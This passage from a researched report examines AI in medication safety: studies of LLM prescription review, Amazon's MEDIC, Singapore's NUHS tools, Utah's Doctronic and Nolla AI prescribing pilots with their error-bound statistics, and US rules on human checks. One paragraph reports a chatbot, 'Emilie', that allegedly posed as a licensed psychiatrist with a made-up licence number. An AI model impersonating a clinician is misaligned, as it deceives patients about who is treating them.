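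These scores are low partly because an answer that put the error in the wrong category got zero. The pharmacists also had no reference books. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026), published in October, compares five LLMs on 100 prescriptions from a national skills competition, again using official model answers. Tests like these measure knowledge of medicines well, but competition prescriptions don't contain accidental omissions like the missing warfarin.

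### When the LLM writes the regimen

An LLM can also draft the whole list of medicines for the pharmacist to correct. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025) tested this with seven fictional intensive care patients. Four LLMs each wrote an updated medication list for every patient, and seven critical care pharmacists reviewed each list without knowing which model had written it.

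| Model | Ratings that reported a life-threatening recommendation | Regimens with at least one such rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 of 49 (16.3%) | 3 of 7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 14 of 49 (28.6%) | 6 of 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19 of 49 (38.8%) | 7 of 7 |
| Claude 2 | 28 of 49 (57.1%) | 7 of 7 |

Each model wrote only seven regimens, which received 49 ratings in total. Pharmacists reported a life-threatening recommendation in 16.3% to 57.1% of these ratings, depending on the model, but the paper's abstract gives the figures as percentages of regimens. The pharmacists often disagreed. For the three GPT-4 regimens that caused concern, they reported a danger to life in only eight of 21 ratings. Some of the other reviewers may have removed the same drug without considering it life-threatening, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on one pharmacist to recognise every dangerous regimen.

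The researchers ran the tests in the autumn of 2023, so all four models are long out of date, and the percentages are a poor guide to the LLMs of late 2026. The study also had no regimens written by doctors or pharmacists for comparison. The reviewers would have continued only 55% to 67% of the drugs the LLMs recommended, but they might have changed a colleague's list too. Many of the changes they wanted were meant to improve a treatment rather than prevent harm.

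### How Amazon's MEDIC rewrites directions

Doctors often write directions in shorthand, and a pharmacy technician retypes them for the label. A slip at this point can be fatal. Methotrexate, for example, is a drug that some patients take once a week, and a label that says "once daily" can kill. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe MEDIC, a system that suggests the wording to technicians at Amazon Pharmacy. If a doctor writes "1 tab po qd pain", it works roughly like this:

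1. Fixed rules turn abbreviations into ordinary English, so "po" becomes "by mouth" and "qd" becomes "once daily".
2. A small language model, DistilBERT, picks out the verb, dose, route, frequency and any extra information. It does not correct the doctor at this stage.
3. The software compares these parts with a medication database. It fills in a missing part if the database lists one, such as "take" for a tablet.
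4. It puts the parts in a standard order: "Take one tablet by mouth once daily for pain."
5. The technician accepts or edits the suggestion, and a pharmacist verifies the result.

MEDIC makes no suggestion when part of the directions conflicts with the database (such as "apply" for a tablet), a part has two different values, there is a dose but no verb, the frequency is missing, or a tablet or capsule has no dose. This happens in roughly 20% of cases, and the technician then types the directions.

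Much of MEDIC's safety comes from withholding suggestions in difficult cases. Pais and colleagues compared it with a larger language model trained on 1.5 million past directions. Across 1,200 prescriptions, the larger model's suggestions would have caused about 1.5 times as many near misses, which are errors that a pharmacist catches and sends back for correction. On the prescriptions where MEDIC did make a suggestion, the larger model would have caused about 40% fewer near misses, but it also produced confident directions for the difficult cases that MEDIC left to people. A 2023-era version of Claude, given ten examples, would have caused 4.4 times as many near misses as MEDIC. One of the errors was an extra insulin dose at bedtime.

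MEDIC also compares the technician's typed version with the doctor's original. If the doctor wrote "once weekly" for methotrexate and the technician typed "once daily", the software should flag the difference. If the doctor wrote "once daily" by mistake, the two versions would match, and the pharmacist would have to catch the error in order review.

When Amazon Pharmacy introduced MEDIC, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). AHRQ PSNet's *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site, gives the reduction as 3%, which appears to be a typing error.

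The 33% figure comes from a before-and-after comparison with Amazon's previous software, not from a randomised trial, so other changes at the pharmacy may have contributed. The measure is also flawed because a near miss counts only if the pharmacist notices it. If pharmacists had begun to check less carefully because the directions looked more polished, near misses would have fallen even though more errors reached patients. Technicians made fewer edits to the suggestions, which fits with better wording but could also mean less scrutiny. Counting the wrong labels that reached patients, or testing with planted errors, would help to show whether the directions had improved or the checks had become less careful.

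### Singapore's NUHS platform

On August 4, Singapore's National University Health System (NUHS, 2026) announced a platform of four AI tools that it plans to use for pharmacy tasks. Two compare a patient's medicines at admission and discharge and identify what changed. MedTriage selects the patients who need a pharmacist to explain their medicines in person, while others can use home delivery or a collection locker. MedVerify checks orders for doses, contraindications and interactions, and highlights those that need a pharmacist's attention. It flagged one patient's order for metoclopramide and olanzapine, which can cause movement disorders when taken together.

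| Measured in testing | Planned or expected |
|---|---|
| Admission tool: 88.0% accuracy | Gradual introduction from the end of 2027 |
| Discharge tool: 90.5% accuracy | Up to 850 pharmacist hours saved a week |
| MedTriage: 100% accuracy | Up to $2 million in savings |
| MedVerify: about 95% accuracy, in "pre-validation" testing | More time for complex clinical work |

So far, the evidence covers the tools' accuracy, not time saved or harm prevented. The announcement doesn't say how many cases the tests included. This matters most for MedTriage's perfect score, because even if it got 50 out of 50 right, its true error rate could still be around 6%. NUHS pharmacists review almost 6,600 medication orders a day, and at 95% accuracy, MedVerify would be wrong about some 330 of them. Because accuracy counts missed problems and false alarms together, these errors could be mostly harmless false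 alarms or mostly dangerous misses.

NUHS reports that its pharmacists now spend 850 hours a week on these tasks, and it eventually aims to save "up to" 850 hours. Saving all of them would leave no time for a human check, but the project's leaders describe the tools as support for pharmacists, so the real saving will presumably be smaller. Checking orders takes about 310 hours a week, or roughly half a minute per order, so pharmacists could use the saved time to look more closely at the orders MedVerify highlights and at a sample of the rest.

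In Drug Topics' *Q&A* (2026), Diyaben Patel, a clinical pharmacist in Indiana, argues that workflow design has to account for tired and rushed pharmacists who trust the software too readily.

### Alert fatigue

The rule-based alerts that hospitals already use do help. Ong and colleagues cite an analysis of 68 trials in which decision support improved prescribing behaviour by 4.4%. But the alerts usually draw on little information about the patient, so many are irrelevant. For example, a warning about clarithromycin and warfarin may appear even if the doctor has already arranged extra blood tests. After dismissing many such alerts, clinicians begin to dismiss new ones without reading them properly, which is called alert fatigue.

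Ong and colleagues report that doctors override as many as 95% of safety alerts in some settings. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues gave a range of 49% to 96%. An override is not necessarily a mistake. Karen Nanji and colleagues studied more than 150,000 alerts in US outpatient care in 2014. Clinicians overrode about half of them, and reviewers who examined a sample of those overrides judged about half appropriate. A high override rate could come from careless clinicians or from useless alerts, so a hospital needs to know which alerts its clinicians override and why.

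An LLM could reduce irrelevant alerts by checking the notes for signs that the doctor has already dealt with the risk. The trials do not yet show that this works. Ong and colleagues did not compare their LLM with a rule-based system, and in their initial tests only 35% of the problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported were real.

Qwen did better in the Shanghai study, where 62 of its 77 flags were correct. But 29% of the study's prescriptions were inappropriate, which made each flag more likely to be correct. If only 3% had been inappropriate, the same sensitivity and specificity would have produced about 96 false alarms and 30 correct warnings per 1,000 prescriptions. With about three false alarms for every correct warning, pharmacists might soon start to ignore the LLM too.

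### The 38-fold overdose at UCSF

In July 2013, a 16-year-old at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) took 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one, after several human and automated checks failed to stop the order. Robert Wachter, a doctor at UCSF, tells the story in *The Digital Doctor* (2015). The patient had come in for a colonoscopy. At home he took one double-strength tablet of Septra, which contains 160 mg of the antibiotic trimethoprim, twice a day.

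1. **The original order.** The patient weighed 38.6 kg, and hospital policy required doctors to order by weight for children under 40 kg. The doctor ordered 5 mg per kg, and the software calculated 193 mg.
2. **The pharmacist's first review.** No tablet contained 193 mg. The pharmacist could not round the dose by more than 5% without a new order, so he asked the doctor to reorder 160 mg. This was a correct and careful check, but it created the opportunity for the serious error.
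3. **The new order.** The doctor typed "160", but the unit was still set to mg per kg. The software multiplied 160 by 38.6 and arrived at about 6,176 mg, or 38½ tablets.
4. **The doctor's alert.** The software warned of an overdose. The doctor was used to seeing alerts that didn't matter and dismissed it. The warning for this enormous dose looked much like one for a trivial excess.
5. **The pharmacist's second review.** The pharmacist expected to see the 160 mg he had asked for, and he was busy with other work. He also dismissed an alert and approved the order. UCSF's pharmacists were getting alerts on nearly half of about 350,000 medication orders a month.
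6. **The robot.** The pharmacy's packaging robot prepared 38½ tablets. It worked from the approved order and had no means of judging whether the dose made sense.
7. **The nurse and the barcode scanner.** The nurse, who was working on an unfamiliar ward, thought the number strange. But a doctor and a pharmacist had approved it, and the scanner confirmed that the tablets matched the order. She gave them to the patient.

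Hours later, the patient had a seizure and briefly stopped breathing. He survived.

The order had passed through a doctor, a pharmacist, a nurse and several computer systems, but these were not independent checks. The pharmacist expected a particular answer, the robot and the scanner used the order he had approved, and the nurse trusted all of them. The scanner made matters worse because it reassured the nurse, the only person who had noticed that something was wrong. It could confirm that the tablets matched the order, but not that the order was safe.

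Tablet-recognition AI would have passed the bottle too, since every tablet was the right drug. An LLM reviewing the order might well have flagged a single dose of 38½ antibiotic tablets, but its warning would have gone to a doctor and a pharmacist who had each just dismissed a warning. A fixed dose limit would have blocked the order without any AI. According to Wachter, UCSF had decided against maximum doses because a teaching hospital treats patients with rare diseases who may need unusual doses. A limit of ten times the usual dose would have inconvenienced few of those patients and still blocked this order before it reached the pharmacist.

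## What happens when AI prescribes without a clinician?

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved programme of its kind in the United States. In October, Utah let a second AI system write initial prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Both pilots started with a physician checking every prescription before it went to a pharmacy, and in both, those checks are due to decrease in stages. Most of the evidence so far therefore comes from closely supervised AI, and very little of it shows what happens without supervision.

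Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the pilots. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says the office can waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with up to two extensions, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. For these pilots, that agency promises not to act against a company for authorising prescriptions without a licence. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

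### How a Doctronic renewal works

The first pilot uses software from Doctronic, a company that offers a medical chatbot and video visits with doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the title, describes how a renewal should work:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside company. This also stops one person from using several accounts to collect extra refills.
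2. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, the dose and the patient's name, and turns the patient away if it can't match them.
3. The software looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds patients' dispensing records. If a doctor has since changed the dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician.
4. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether there are side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses, and any blood tests the patient should have had.
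5. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It can approve the same drug at the same dose for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a physician, which the agreement calls escalation.
6. The pharmacist receives the renewal with a note that it came from an AI system, and can refer it back to one of Doctronic's physicians.

The AI must escalate a case if the information conflicts, the case is too complex or the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. They can renew a drug only a limited number of times before they must see a clinician in person or by video. The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance (a drug the law restricts because people may abuse it).

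These steps protect well against fraud and against renewing an outdated prescription, but less well when the patient leaves something out. Suppose the woman with the cough asks to renew naproxen, a painkiller on Doctronic's list that can cause bleeding in someone on warfarin, and forgets to mention that she takes warfarin. Her dispensing record would probably show it, but the agreement leaves open whether the AI checks that record for interactions or relies on her answers. The record couldn't show a kidney problem found by a recent blood test.

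### The three phases of physician review

| Phase | Patients, in the original agreement | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| Three | Everyone after that | A sample of 5% to 10% each month |

Reports differ on what the 250 refers to. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* stated in January that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement signed in October 2025 set the limit at 250 patients overall. The state later changed this, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 prescriptions in each medication group, as well as the office's approval, before that group can move to phase two.

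The change makes phase one much more informative. Doctronic's list has about 190 drugs, so with 250 patients, physicians would have reviewed only one or two renewals per drug on average. They might have seen dozens of renewals for cholesterol tablets and none for a blood thinner. The original agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health drugs. If the state's groups match these classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every class can leave phase one.

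The state last confirmed in spring 2026 that the pilot was in phase one. It is unclear whether any medication group has since moved to phase two, or on what terms the pilot has continued since its first 12 months ended in October.

The original agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for moving on. The office must therefore judge whether the results are good enough to approve the move.

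### Results from the first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's data for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and judged 69% of the escalations appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, that gives:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
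|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalated the case | 193 | 87 |

"Agreed" here means only that the physician judged a renewal appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. In the 65 disagreements over renewals, the physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. Not all of these renewals would have been harmful, and perhaps very few would have been, but without a physician checking beforehand, all 65 would have gone to the pharmacy.

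The 87 unnecessary escalations took up physicians' time and made patients wait. The state's office called such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't in a hurry to reduce the caution. That seems right, because the AI could easily escalate fewer cases by approving more doubtful ones.

The reviewers were physicians licensed in Utah. They probably worked for Doctronic, since each company in the programme employs a physician whose name goes on its refills, and the agreement sends escalated cases to Doctronic's physicians. TechTarget reports percentages but not the number of cases. If physicians reviewed only 100 recommended renewals, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 84% and 95%. If they reviewed 1,000, the range would be 89% to 93%.

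The 91% would be hard to interpret even if it came from many cases. Nobody has reported how often two physicians would agree about the same renewals. The physicians were also reviewing decisions the AI had already made, so automation bias may have led them to accept some they wouldn't have made themselves. Doctronic could test this by giving some physicians the same information without the AI's recommendation.

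After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the state of any serious safety incident. Doctronic analysed the cases where its AI and the physicians disagreed, and rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

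This is mildly reassuring about the AI and a physician working together. It doesn't show that the AI is safe on its own, because a physician had to approve every renewal. Harm could also have gone unreported if a patient became ill weeks later and nobody connected the illness to the renewal.

Doctronic's other main evidence is a company study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But those patients had new complaints, while renewals are mostly for long-term drugs. The researchers also included Doctronic's founders. One of them, Adam Oskowitz, told Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but neither the study nor the pilot comes close to supporting that.

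### What can 250 cases prove?

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find none that would have caused serious harm. The true rate of serious errors could still be well above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no serious errors in 250 cases is (1 − *p*)^250. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 1.2%.

The shortcut used earlier for random samples, which puts the limit at about 3/*n*, is called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

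| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A rate of 1.2% would mean 120 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. The real rate is probably much lower, since 1.2% is an upper limit, not an estimate. But 250 cases are too few to distinguish a very safe system from a fairly dangerous one. An AI that made a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 renewals would have about a 78% chance of making none in 250.

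The original agreement's first two phases covered 1,250 patients, after which physicians would have begun to review only a sample. Finding no errors in those 1,250 cases would have ruled out an error rate above about 1 in 400. Under the new rule, each medication group gets its own 250 reviews. If reviews of nine groups found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 0.13% for the average renewal, but still 1.2% for blood thinners alone.

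If physicians noticed only 60% of serious errors, the limit after 250 cases would rise from 1.2% to 2%. The calculation also assumes that later patients are similar to the first ones and that the software stays the same. In a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary cited by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that companies may significantly change an AI tool after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. If Doctronic replaced its underlying model, the earlier cases would be weaker evidence about the new model.

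Requiring 30,000 perfect cases would be too strict for many drugs, because physicians also make mistakes with renewals. If they make a serious error in 1 of every 500 renewals, an AI that makes one in every 2,000 would be an improvement. Utah has no such figure for its physicians, so it can't yet tell whether the AI would be better or worse than the usual process.

### The licensing board's objections

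On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signers complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. They also argued that renewals are more than routine paperwork, because each one requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Without this review, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

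The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They pointed out that the AI has to ask about what the board had listed, and that a physician still approved every renewal. They concluded that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

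Physician approval was a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't address the board's objection to the later phases, in which patients will receive drugs before a physician has looked at the case, and most cases will eventually get no review. Rates of agreement also won't resolve the board's concern about outdated treatment, because a reviewing physician may agree that renewing a blood pressure drug is safe even though a doctor who knew the patient would have switched them to a better one.

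The dispute changed the programme. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the state's AI office and comments on new proposals. Outside evaluators will also review these proposals on clinical and technical grounds. The state also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets.

### Missing records and missed doses

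Critics also objected that Doctronic's AI doesn't have the patient's full medical record. In a May 6 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) accepted much of this criticism. A dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not blood test results, blood pressure readings or a new diagnosis the patient doesn't mention. The office conceded that this information matters most in the care of long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

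The office still decided not to require full records, partly because ordinary renewals often happen without them. Doctors covering for colleagues approve lists of requests with little individual review, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. A Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, usually for up to 30 days, without the prescriber's permission. These comparisons are fair, but an emergency refill is meant to cover a short gap, whereas Doctronic can renew a drug for 90 days and then renew it again.

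The office's other argument is less convincing. The office argues in its memo that full records would add only modest protection because Doctronic's list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, and the office describes kidney tests as relevant to that drug in the same memo. The list also includes chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and the office proposes that patients have a recent blood test on file before they can continue it.

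The memo proposes similar safeguards for other riskier drugs. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all help prevent blood clots, the AI would ask patients about bleeding, recent or planned procedures, and newly started painkillers such as aspirin. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results, a physician visit after about 90 days and a physician's review twice a year. The office also proposed that Doctronic encourage every patient, on their first or second visit to its platform, to share their records or book a free video visit. If a patient declined to share their records, Doctronic would have to note the reason.

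The state's main reason for continuing is access to medicines. The memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also cites research linking missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle uses the same figure in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

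Easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. They would help a man who runs out of blood pressure tablets because he can't get an appointment, but not someone who forgets to take them, stops because of side effects or can't afford them. For that man, the alternative to an AI renewal is no tablets at all. A small risk of error may be well worth taking, as it probably was for the young people with diabetes who would otherwise have missed their eye examinations.

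The state doesn't yet know how many patients are in this position. Three months into the pilot, its office had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about round-the-clock access and support in several languages. Phase one is also a poor test of the benefits because patients still have to wait for a physician to approve the renewal. The state would need to compare Doctronic's patients with similar patients who renew their prescriptions the usual way to measure the effect on missed doses.

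### Nolla's first prescriptions for acne

When an AI renews a prescription, a clinician has already decided that the patient needs the drug, but Nolla Health's AI makes that decision itself. The company's pilot began on October 5, 2026, and HealthDay (2026) reports that it covers eight acne medicines, all applied to the skin.

Patients pay about $5 a month for Nolla's app, which scans their face and asks about their health. The AI scores the acne from clear to severe, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It passes uncertain cases to a physician. Patients check in weekly afterwards. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the pilot is limited to adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system, among others. Nolla must report any adverse event to the state within 24 hours.

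Physician review will decrease in three stages:

| Patients | Review | Highest serious error rate still plausible after a perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Before the prescription goes out | 3% |
| Next 400 | Weekly, after it has gone out | 0.6%, counting all 500 |
| Everyone after that | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month | Depends on the number reviewed |

KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* gives a different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. HealthDay's figures draw on the *Los Angeles Times*. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* also reports monthly reviews in the last stage.

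The pilot will never be large enough to rule out very rare errors. Nolla estimates that about 100,000 people in Utah have active acne. Even if every one of them got a prescription and physicians reviewed the first 500 and 10% of the rest, they would review only about 10,450 cases. Finding no serious errors in those cases would rule out a serious error rate above roughly 1 in 3,500.

That may be enough for acne creams. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and some of the drugs are available without a prescription. A patient who gets the wrong cream can usually stop using it. A weekly review can still help in most cases, because the patient will have used the cream for only a few days. The greater danger is treating a patient who shouldn't be in the pilot. The drug list includes some retinoids, which doctors generally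 avoid prescribing during pregnancy, and the app depends on the patient to know and report that she is pregnant.

According to NDTV Profit, Nolla says its AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests. As with Doctronic, this figure doesn't show how serious the disagreements were. Some may not have been errors, since two dermatologists might reasonably choose different creams for the same patient.

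Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. This is an improvement on the Doctronic pilot, whose reviewers probably worked for the company. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, still objects to AI practising medicine alone. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that such tools should meet the same very high standards as humans, but that he doesn't think they can.

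Nolla already wants to expand. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that he hopes to treat patients as young as 13 and that the company is exploring birth control. Good results with acne creams would be weak evidence for either expansion. Hormonal contraceptives can cause blood clots, and a prescriber has to ask different questions before prescribing them.

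Utah has approved three other health pilots. Legion Health and August AI may use AI to refill existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness may offer pelvic floor therapy through an app. August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval before they reduce human oversight.

### How UpDoc differs

UpDoc, the insulin app described earlier, gives its AI much less freedom than either Utah pilot, because the LLM handles only the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates each dose.

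| | Doctronic | Nolla | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a clinician decides beforehand | The drug and dose, at an earlier visit | The list of drugs the AI may use | The patient's treatment plan |
| What the software decides | Whether to continue the drug | Whether to treat the acne, and with what | The next insulin dose, within the plan |
| What happens after a serious mistake | The patient may take an unsuitable drug for up to 90 days | The patient may use an unsuitable cream | The patient's blood sugar may fall dangerously low within hours |

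An error with insulin is far more dangerous than one with acne cream. But UpDoc's dosing algorithm always gives the same dose for the same readings, so its developers can thoroughly test whether it follows the doctor's rules without needing 30,000 patients. The LLM is harder to test. If a patient reports a blood sugar reading of 150 and the LLM records it as 250, the algorithm will work correctly but calculate the dose for 250. A maximum dose in the doctor's plan would limit the harm, even if no clinician looked at that day's reading.

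Doctronic could use the same approach for some of its riskier drugs. A patient's own doctor could decide in advance how many times the AI may renew apixaban, and which blood test results the patient must have first. The AI would then follow a plan made by someone who knows the patient's history. This wouldn't help patients without a doctor, the group the state most wants to reach.

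## Which decisions must a human verify by law?

No general law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a person to check every AI-assisted medical decision. The rules vary by decision and are loosest for diagnosis, which also has the fewest other checks.

| Decision | Who must make or check it | When | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Usually a licensed clinician, though regulators have allowed some autonomous tests | Rarely specified | How closely the clinician must check the AI's answer |
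| Prescribing | A licensed prescriber | Before the pharmacy dispenses the drug | Whether a US state can let AI take the prescriber's place |
| Dispensing | A pharmacist, or staff whom a pharmacist supervises | Before the patient gets the drug, except in emergencies | How much of the check software may do |
| Refusing to pay for treatment | A doctor or other qualified clinician, in California and parts of Medicare | Before the refusal | How much time the clinician must spend on it |

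### Diagnosis in the United States

US states decide who may practise medicine, while the FDA regulates medical products, including some software. State licensing laws generally reserve diagnosis for licensed clinicians, but they rarely specify how a clinician should check an AI's answer.

State boards can act against software that poses as a doctor. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint against Character Technologies over a chatbot called Emilie, which allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, gave a made-up licence number and offered psychiatric assessments. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a review by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls this the first case in which a state medical board has accused a chatbot of practising medicine without authorisation. The company says its characters are fictional. The complaint relies heavily on the false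 claim to be a doctor, so a win for the board might not affect a diagnostic tool openly presented as software. But Holland & Knight notes that in many states, offering a diagnosis may be enough to break the law.

For the FDA, much depends on whether a clinician is able to check the software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some clinical decision support from the rules for medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, explains that exempt software must meet four conditions:

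1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single laboratory results and published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and is not meant to replace that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

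For the woman with the cough, the guidance would probably work out as follows:

| Software | Is it a medical device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for pneumonia on her X-ray | Yes | It analyses a medical image |
| Gives her doctor a list of possible diagnoses, based on her symptoms and blood tests | No, if the doctor can review the basis | It supports the doctor's judgement |
| Warns her doctor about clarithromycin and warfarin | No, on the same condition | It matches her drugs to reference information |
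| Predicts whether she will have a heart attack in the next 24 hours | Yes | The doctor may not have time to review the basis |
| Gives the list of possible diagnoses to her directly | Yes | The user is a patient |

Software can qualify for the exemption if its maker designs it so that a clinician can review the basis for its advice, but the exemption does not require anyone to do that review. Software that counts as a device may not need a human check at all, as with the autonomous eye screening that the FDA authorised in 2018. The FDA relies on its own review of the product for devices, whereas for exempt software it relies on the clinician to review the advice.

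The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, and how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected patient data. This second recommendation may be the most useful one for the woman with the cough. If the screen showed that nobody had updated her medication list for two years, her doctor might ask what else she takes and learn about the warfarin.

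The FDA warns in its guidance that automation bias gets worse when a clinician has to act quickly, so software for urgent decisions can't qualify for the exemption. For other decisions, the FDA mostly relies on giving clinicians more information. The radiology experiment with GPT-4's explanations gave little reason to expect this to help them catch errors. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for the advice, but it sets no minimum share of errors users should catch.

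The guidance is also lenient towards software that gives a single answer. The FDA considers that a specific diagnosis or instruction goes beyond supporting a clinician, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". An overconfident AI could wrongly rate heart failure as highly improbable and show the doctor only pneumonia, when the doctor would most need to see the alternatives.

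McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that more products can now go on sale without prior FDA review. It discusses a nearly identical version of the guidance, released on January 6. The guidance is not legally binding, so developers can meet the Cures Act's conditions in other ways.

### California's new law on clinical AI

An April 2026 draft of California's Assembly Bill 1979 (AB 1979) would have required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on decision support output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). A licensed professional would also have had to use independent judgement when approving a decision based on that output.

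The California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored the bill. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed it, arguing that its broad definition of AI could cover tools already regulated and in wide use. By July, lawmakers had softened the wording, and the Medical Board of California was neutral on the new version. The governor signed the bill on September 30, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

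The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires providers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". A doctor who accepts every suggestion without reading it still has that ability. A hospital would more likely break this rule by preventing doctors from changing the AI's choice, or perhaps by giving them too little time to judge it. Some summaries, such as Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), make the law sound stricter by describing it as requiring steps to ensure that a provider "exercises" independent judgment.

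A much firmer part of AB 1979 bars hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. A Californian clinic therefore couldn't copy Utah's acne pilot. AB 1979 does not list the reserved functions, so whether a clinic may use an autonomous eye test depends on how other California laws classify reading the photographs. The ban also names only certain kinds of provider, so a software company that deals directly with patients might fall outside it. A licensing board could still accuse such a company of practising medicine without a licence.

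The governor vetoed a related bill, AB 2575, that would have protected health workers from retaliation for following or rejecting AI advice. According to Holland & Knight, he considered the bill's standard of proof impractical and doubted that the state's labour commissioner had the medical expertise to judge such disputes. Without that protection, a nurse who fears punishment for overriding the software may not use the judgement that the new law, AB 1979, protects.

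Texas has a more direct rule. Since September 2025, clinicians there who use AI for diagnosis have had to review the records the AI creates, following the state medical board's standards. A clinician could still review them badly, for example by skimming a fluent summary that leaves out the patient's warfarin.

### Diagnosis in the European Union and the United Kingdom

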